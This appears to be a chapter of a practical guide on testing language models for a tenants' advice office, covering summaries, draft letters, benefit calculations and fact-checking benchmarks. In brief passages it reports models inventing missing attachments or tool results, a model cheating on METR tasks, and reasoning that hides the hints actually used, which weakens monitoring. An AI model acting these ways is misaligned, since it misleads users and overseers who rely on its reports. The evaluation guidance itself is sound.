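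OpenAI tests for a similar failure by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measuring how often a model answers anyway. According to the GPT-5 system card, o3 answered 87% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 9%.

Later models had a higher rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the test under two kinds of output requirement.

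| Output requirement | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the strict format instead of reporting that the image was missing. The format accounts for only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 also did worse under lenient requirements.

An office template can create the same conflict. If the model must fill in the landlord's name, the arrears and the notice date, the template should let it enter "not in the document" for any of them, or "no readable document" for the whole form.

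Results from 2026 are better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April publication *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview*, describes a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. OpenAI gave models tasks that needed an unavailable search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

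These tests cover missing images, attachments and tools. An office will also encounter half-readable scans and files that stop midway, so its own test should include those.

### Testing the advice office's summaries

The office could draw 300 documents at random from its recent files. For each one, a caseworker lists the points the summary must include, and the model then writes a summary of no more than 250 words. A second caseworker checks whether the summary includes those points, checks every claim against the document, notes any conclusion stronger than the document supports, and grades the summary on the office's severity scale. At 12 claims per summary and half a minute per claim, checking the claims alone would take 30 hours. A model judge could do the initial checking if the office measured its errors on a sample that people had checked.

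The table shows illustrative results, counting failures of grade 2 or worse and putting each failed summary under its main fault.

| Main fault | Summaries | Worst example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 4 | Gave the arrears as £640 instead of £460 |
| Omission | 6 | Left out a court deadline |
| Overgeneralisation | 2 | Reported one tenant's agreement to leave as the whole household's |
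| **Total** | **12 (4%)** | |

If each summary with an unsupported statement or overgeneralisation contains one faulty claim, the documents support 99.8% of the 3,600 claims. But 4% of the summaries fail, and checking claims alone would have found only half of those failures.

The office should test separately how the model handles missing documents, because a random sample of its files would contain few or none. It could send 60 requests that have no attachment, or only a blank scan or a link to a login page. Suppose the model invents a summary in 3 of them, or 5%. If one upload in 100 fails, 5 of the office's 500 summary requests a month will lack a document, and the model will invent a summary about once every four months. The Wilson interval for 3 in 60 is 2% to 14%, so the true frequency could be between about once a year and once every six weeks. The office could prevent many of these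 cases by using ordinary software to check that each file contains readable text before sending it to the model.

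## Assess drafting

An assessor can check a summary against its source, but there is no such document for a draft letter, because what it should say depends largely on what the person asking for it wants. A caseworker who types "Write to the landlord about the damp" may want a friendly reminder, because the tenant and landlord get on well, or a formal complaint that she can later show to a court. A good reminder and a good complaint might have hardly a sentence in common.

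People also expect to edit a draft, so it can have faults and still be useful. A stiff opening takes ten seconds to fix, while a letter that argues the wrong point may take longer to fix than to rewrite. But the time an error takes to fix is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A wrong figure, such as £640 instead of £460, takes two seconds to correct but could do harm if nobody notices it.

Assessors use four main measures, and each misses something important.

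| Measure | What the assessor does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated constraints | Checks whether the draft follows instructions such as "no more than 300 words" | Whether the letter is accurate or persuasive |
| Expert preference | Asks professionals to compare the draft with a colleague's work | How bad the losing drafts are |
| Editing time | Times a person until she has a letter she would send | Errors she does not notice |
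| Invented facts and references | Checks each one against the case file or original source | Omissions, poor judgement and bad tone |

### Following instructions

Software can check many constraints quickly. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the prompts.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether such scores hold up when the prompt changes slightly. They used a language model to write nine altered versions of each prompt. Three versions reword the prompt, and three add a compatible instruction, such as a request for a blank line between paragraphs. The other three change a detail of a constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or change the task if the constraint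 has no detail to adjust.

The measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 cases in which a model satisfies the constraints, original or adjusted, in all ten versions of the prompt. It differs from pass^10, which repeats the same prompt ten times. GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10 of the 46 models tested, at 78.4%. The table shows its results for four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Success on single prompts | Success on all ten versions |
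|---|---|---|
| Include a title | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Keep to a word count | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Use JSON, a data format | 88.8% | 52.9% |
| Write only in capitals | 80.4% | 44.0% |

Independent failures would have left GPT-5 with only 66% on all ten word-count versions, so its failures clustered in a few cases.

Adding an instruction to a prompt caused more failures than rewording it. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases. When the three versions each added an instruction instead, it passed all four prompts in 86.5% of cases. A caseworker who adds "and put the date at the top" may therefore get a letter that exceeds its word limit.

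Repeating the same prompt would have missed many of these failures. Llama 3.3 70B had a pass^10 of 85.6% but a reliable@10 of 71.0%. Part of that gap may come from some prompts being harder, since "around 450 words" is harder to satisfy than "at least 400".

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since its release in August 2025, so these scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but it doesn't check content, so a 400-word letter about the wrong flat would pass.

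An office can also reduce this kind of failure cheaply by having software check each draft and request another if it breaks a rule. Dong and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, it beat Llama 3.3 70B, which had one attempt per prompt. Automatic checking works for word counts but not for persuasiveness, which no program can reliably recognise in a letter.

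### Comparing drafts with professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models with professionals on realistic work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

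Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. It stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Graders asked for an overall preference can therefore choose a better-looking document over a more accurate one.

Preferences also vary between graders, who agreed only 71% of the time. When other professionals reviewed a sample of the work that GPT-5 had lost with, they preferred it to the human's in about 23% of their ratings. In about 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings suggest that no more than about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. For an office that needs only an adequate letter, that figure is more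 useful than the win rate.

The 47.6% is now out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs its own version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it in June 2026, with a score of 1932. The score compares models with each other, so it does not show how often professionals would prefer Fable 5's work to a colleague's.

GDPval is only partly about drafting. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and many require spreadsheets, slides or other files. They exclude work that depends on personal information or on communication between people, both of which matter in a tenant's case. The prompts also give far more context than a busy caseworker would. GPT-5 did worse on shortened prompts, which averaged 42% of the original length, because it struggled to work out the missing context. The advice office should therefore test the model on requests as its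 caseworkers type them.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. Most of its 240 projects are past work bought from freelancers. Each includes a client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

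| Date of result | Agent or model | Projects completed to that standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where the other models listed score between 17.9% and 21.3%. The rise reflects both better models and a change in the tests. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that the mid-2026 tests added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges, but the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold.

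The human evaluators in the 2025 study agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every project that evaluators had accepted, and found no mistakes in a sample of 50 rejections.

The index provides very little evidence about how well a model drafts letters. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, business writing and sales copywriting when they gathered projects, partly because AI could already do much of that work. Most of the remaining projects are design, video, audio, architecture and similar work. Readers therefore can't infer from Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% that it would fail at 59% of an office's letters.

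### Measuring editing time

A model can write a draft in seconds and still save little time. In GDPval, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work met the professional's standard 39% of the time. If a professional reviews one attempt and does the task herself whenever it falls short, the average time in minutes is:

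4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but this procedure was only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which met the standard 12.5% of the time, the procedure was slower than working alone.

These estimates assume that the professional discards any draft worse than her own work. A caseworker would usually correct a weak draft, which may be quicker, or accept one that is merely adequate. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that the calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

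To measure directly how much time a model saves, an office could randomly assign half its letters to caseworkers who start from the model's draft and half to caseworkers who start from a blank page, then time each letter until it is ready to send. Without random assignment, caseworkers might use the model mainly for easy letters, which would exaggerate the saving.

Short editing times can also mean that caseworkers have stopped reading the drafts carefully or are sending them unread. Someone else should therefore check the finished letters from both groups for errors.

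Counting the words an editor changes is easier than timing the edit, but less informative because the count doesn't show how much the changes matter. Changing "can" to "cannot" is a one-word edit that reverses the advice, while an editor with firm views on style might replace fifty words without improving the draft.

### Invented references

A letter that cites a law or court case looks authoritative even if the model made up the citation. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental health conditions and searched for every publication it cited.

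| Topic | Citations | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| **Total** | **176** | **35** | **20%** |

Of the 141 citations to real publications, 64 contained errors. Newer models may make far fewer errors. The differences between topics are more likely to last, because they fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess at facts that are rare in their training text. An office should therefore test references on obscure points of housing law separately from those on common ones.

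Invented citations have also reached many courts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions about them. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

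Consulting firms have published invented references too. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the price of a $290,000 government report that cited nonexistent research papers and misquoted a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). In June 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined a KPMG report on AI and customer service. It found that only 5 of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

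EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* quotes GPTZero's explanation that 28 of the other 40 gave a reworded title or false details for a real source, which leaves 12 that may have been entirely invented. Checking the references would not have been enough, because the text also contained errors. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* describes false claims about how organisations such as UBS and Transport for London used AI. The organisations disputed the claims, and the Financial Times verified the errors.

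These cases prove that such failures happen and that professionals miss them, but they do not show how often. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, not every fake citation, and nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. The 2,184 bad filings would be about 1.1% of 200,000 AI-drafted filings, but about 0.01% of 20 million. If courts caught only one bad filing in ten, both rates would be ten times as high.

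The database may be growing because more people are using AI or because judges and opposing lawyers are checking more carefully, so its growth does not show that models are getting worse. The KPMG figures describe one report, which may not be typical, since reports with sound references seldom make the news.

A test with a known number of attempts avoids this problem. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that search for documents before answering. An office can calculate its own rate by looking up every reference in a random sample of drafts. The checker should confirm that each source exists, that its details are right, and that it supports the point in the letter.

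### Testing the advice office's letters

The office could draw 200 letter requests at random from its recent files, along with the documents caseworkers attached. The model would draft a letter for each request. One caseworker would then score the content and another the style, without seeing each other's scores.

The first caseworker checks every fact against the file and looks up every reference. She also checks that the letter asks for the right thing by the right date and doesn't admit or offer anything without the tenant's agreement. She grades any errors on the office's severity scale and counts grade 2 or worse as a failure.

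Software checks the length and layout. The second caseworker then reads each draft beside a letter that a colleague wrote for the same case. The two are unlabelled and in random order, and she decides whether the wording and tone of each are good enough to send. The table shows illustrative results for the model's drafts.

| | Style good enough | Style needs work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content passes | 150 | 38 | 188 |
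| Content fails | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | **160** | **40** | **200** |

The content failure rate is 6%, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. If the office had used a single pass mark for content and style together, 50 letters (25%) would have failed, and 38 of those would have needed only better wording. The office could address the style problems by adding a few example letters to its standing instructions, but that would not correct a wrong deadline.

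Good style did not indicate good content in these letters. Content failed in 10 of the 160 well-written letters (6%) and 2 of the 40 others (5%). A caseworker who checked only the clumsy drafts would therefore miss most of the serious errors.

The office should also alter some requests slightly, as Dong and colleagues did, and score the content again. Suppose the model includes the deadline for repairs when the limit is 300 words but omits it when the limit is 250. A program that checked only word count would pass both letters.

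## Assess reasoning

A caseworker who sees only the result of a benefit calculation, £111, cannot tell whether it is right, even though the calculation has one right answer. The model had to find the tenant's income, pick the rule that applied and work out the deduction, and a mistake in any step could have produced an equally plausible figure.

Language models are now very good at some kinds of reasoning. Systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Contestants must write a rigorous proof for each of the six problems, as Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, so a lucky guess earns few points. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored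 35 out of 42.

AI has also produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems. In November 2026, a committee of outside experts that included Douglas and Gross accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

### Why checked proofs are weak evidence about unchecked answers

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. It doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how many wrong ones it wrote first. A model that fails on nearly every attempt can therefore still prove a theorem, but without a checker, anyone who relied on its first answer would probably be relying on a wrong one.

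Olympiad markers also check every proof, but they mark only six problems. A system with a 61% chance of solving each one would solve all six about 5% of the time.

Mechanical checking has limits. A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement means what its users think it means. Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs, so a benefits program that passes 20 tests on single tenants may still fail when a couple applies. A program can also give wrong results because it follows last year's rules, even if it follows them perfectly.

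Training favours answers that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit research group, recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, another research group, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A benefit calculation is much easier than these tasks, so the results don't predict how often a model will get one wrong. They suggest that success on checkable problems may not carry over to other work.

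### How errors accumulate

If each step of a task independently succeeds with probability p, and any error spoils the result, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model completes each step of a task with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is about ln(s)/ln(p). For an overall success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising the per-step rate by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long.

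Real tasks depart from this formula because models catch some of their own errors. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but finds and fixes four out of five, its effective error rate is 0.2%, and it completes 100 steps correctly 82% of the time instead of 37%.

One early error can cause others. If a model reads a monthly income as a weekly one, every later figure will be wrong even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. When 1% of steps are wrong but the errors come in runs of five, a new run starts only about once in 500 steps, so 100 steps are free of errors about 82% of the time. An assessor who multiplied the average step accuracy over 100 steps would get about 37%, which is far too pessimistic.

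She could also be too optimistic if she measured only the first few steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant success rate would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce that result.

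To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers suggest this is because models learn to predict likely text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

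Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes and could complete far more steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. If a model has a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps without an error, and the steps are independent, it makes about one error every 3,000 steps.

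Later models can also do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, answering immediately, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The model did much better than earlier ones on problems that need several look-ups in a row, similar to the task Sinha and colleagues used.

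### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts (two hours, if the times are one hour and four hours). An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. These lengths are the agent's time horizons, and they measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works.

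*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found the 80% horizon to be about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, it would be only about three times shorter, since ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1. A likely reason for the wider gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches 80% only at lengths where few tasks are too hard for it.

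The gap is wider still in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, extending the fitted curve from a 50% horizon of 12 hours would give a 99% horizon of about 3.5 minutes if the 80% horizon were five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and about 20 seconds if it were ten times shorter.

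Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warns that its 228 tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. An estimate can also depend heavily on whether cheating counts as failure, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

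Critics question the figures for how long the tasks take people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that an error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

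Longer tasks are not always harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Some models may have seen the tasks in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about a third of the tasks from HCAST, METR's main source, had public solutions. *How to game the METR plot* adds that companies train models specifically for the kinds of work METR tests. It also reports that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably.

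For an office, the most important criticism is that the tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from another index and the companies judged success differently. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when software scored it. An office therefore can't use a time horizon to work out how often a model will fail at benefit calculations.

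### Changing a familiar problem

A model can get a standard problem right because it has seen many like it. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of templated school maths problems, to test how much models depend on familiar versions. Most models did somewhat worse when only the names and numbers changed, though GPT-4o scored about 95% either way.

Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more, by up to about 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, then one of the strongest reasoning models. One problem, about how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, included the detail that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. Alternatively, the models may have learned to use every number, because school problems seldom include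 one that doesn't matter. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder.

Changing the details of a simple maths problem now has little effect on the accuracy of the strongest models, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly perfect results on the maths variants in *Humanity's First Exam*. Some other models did much worse, so an office that uses a cheaper model or a low reasoning setting should still test for this effect. The exam does not separately test the effect of adding irrelevant details, and models still sometimes answer a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked.

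The advice office could write variants of its own calculations. Suppose an invented benefit pays a tenant's weekly rent minus 65p for every pound of weekly income above £120. A tenant with rent of £150 and income of £180 gets £150 − 0.65 × £60 = £111.

| Version | Right answer | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | £111 | |
| Income is £200 | £98 | Errors in arithmetic |
| File mentions that her sister, who lives elsewhere, earns £300 | £111 | £0, from adding the sister's income |
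| Rule in the prompt deducts 55p instead of 65p | £117 | £111, from using the familiar rate |

The last two versions matter most. Tenants' files contain many irrelevant facts. Benefit rates also change, so a model may have learned an old rate from thousands of web pages and see the new one only in the prompt.

### What written reasoning shows

A caseworker can use a reasoning model's written working to find an error without redoing the calculation. For example, the working might give a tenant's income as £200 when her payslip shows £180. Working can look sound and still start from a wrong figure, so the caseworker has to check the figures against the file as well as follow the argument.

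She should also read the working when the answer is right. A model that used an income of £200 and a threshold of £140 would still get £111 because the two errors cancel, but it would get another tenant's case wrong.

Written reasoning is less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

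A model's written reasoning tends to be more informative on hard problems. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes evidence that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. This is probably because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but needs written steps for a long calculation. That advantage may shrink as models improve, since GPT-6 Astra can already do some tasks of 15 minutes or more without written reasoning.

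If every figure in a benefit calculation matches the file, the rule is current and each step follows, the working justifies the answer even if the model reached it another way. Whether the working shows how the model reached its answer matters more when the office wants to predict what the model will do next. For example, a statement in the working that the model ignored a tenant's nationality is weak evidence that it did. The office could test this by changing only the nationality and checking whether the answer changes.

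### Testing the advice office's benefit calculations

The office could take 300 recent calculations, about three months' work, and have two caseworkers separately work out the right answer to each. The model would then do every calculation twice in new chats, once without code and once by writing and running code. A caseworker would find the first error in each failed calculation and mark the later steps as if the figures before them were right. Otherwise one misread payslip could be counted as six mistakes. The table shows illustrative results.

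| First error | Model alone | Model running code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure taken from the file | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong rule | 2 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 0 |
| Mistake in the code | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9 (3%)** | **6 (2%)** |

Suppose the same five cases failed both times because of a wrong figure or rule. In that case, code fixed four calculations and spoiled one. If the two methods were equally reliable, five changed results would split at least this unevenly 38% of the time, so the totals alone do not show that code is better. The types of error are stronger evidence, because we would expect code to remove arithmetic mistakes but not misreadings of payslips.

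The office should also run the altered versions of about 40 of the cases both ways. If the rule in the prompt has changed to 55p, code that still deducts 65p will do the arithmetic correctly but use the wrong rate.

If the model writes new code for every tenant, it could make a mistake each time. The office could instead have the model enter the tenant's income, rent and household details in a form that feeds one calculator, which staff have tested and keep up to date. To check a result, a caseworker would then only have to compare the entries with the file.

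## Assess truth verification

A caseworker can check a benefit calculation against the tenant's file and the current rule. If a landlord claims he can end a tenancy with a month's notice, the file may contain his letter and the agreement, but it won't contain the law. The law has to come from the model's training data, a search, or the caseworker.

People use "fact-checking" for three different tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

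| Task | What the model does | What a test needs | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answers a question from what it learned in training | Questions with known answers and the date when each answer was correct | Guesses, or gives an outdated answer |
| Answering with search | Finds pages and bases its answer on them | A check that the answer is right and that the cited pages support it | Uses an old or unsuitable page, or cites a page that doesn't support the answer |
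| Judging a claim | Decides whether someone else's statement is true | True and false claims in realistic proportions | Accepts a false claim, rejects a true one, or judges a slightly different claim |

### Claims that used to be true

Some wrong answers are outdated. When the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Outdated answers can come from the model's training text or from an old page that a search returned.

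Rules also vary by place. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An answer key for housing law should therefore give a date and a nation for every answer, and someone has to update it when the law changes.

### Tests of factual recall

Three well-known benchmarks differ in how they score wrong answers and abstentions. SimpleQA Verified, from Google DeepMind, has 1,000 short factual questions. Its score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law. It adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, then reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Google's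 FACTS suite averages accuracy over four tests, which cover recall, search, images and supplied documents. In its recall test, an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer.

The table applies each rule to two invented models that are asked 100 questions. Both get 60 right, but the bold model gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while the careful model gets 5 wrong and abstains on 35.

| Scoring rule | Bold model | Careful model | A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is |
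|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 63 | 73 | More than half the model's current score (about a third here) |
| AA-Omniscience | 30 | 55 | More than 50% |
| Plain accuracy | 60 | 60 | More than 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro led all three benchmarks in late 2025, with 72% on SimpleQA Verified, 13 on AA-Omniscience and 69% on FACTS. Its AA-Omniscience score was low because, when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of abstaining. The two AA-Omniscience figures imply that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. On FACTS, it scored 76% for recall and 84% for search, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap does not measure how much search helps.

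Newer models have replaced Gemini 3 Pro. A model that recalls more facts doesn't necessarily give fewer false answers. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gave more right answers than its predecessor but also more wrong ones.

### Answers to the public's questions

Benchmark questions usually have one short, stable answer, while people ask about unfolding events and rules with exceptions. Several organisations have tested chatbots on the latter kind of question.

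The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran a study of AI assistants' answers about the news with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to 30 questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

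Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. The rate also varied by question. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers that BBC journalists rated as having significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round of the study, run by the BBC, to 37% in this one. The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they believe AI assistants take readers away from their sites. Journalists at another organisation might also have set a different threshold for "significant".

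Forum AI's later *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers newer products, reports at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. The rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok, with Gemini at 25% and Claude at 41%. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, while the EBU's 20% covers only significant ones, so the higher figure does not show that accuracy has fallen since the EBU's study.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six models on questions about voting in the United States (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline.

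**Public services.** The Open Data Institute, a UK nonprofit, helped build a test closer to the advice office's work. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. They put 7,355 of these questions to seven models and 500 to four OpenAI models. None of the models could search the web.

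A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims that the reference supports with how much of the reference the answer covers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstained | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
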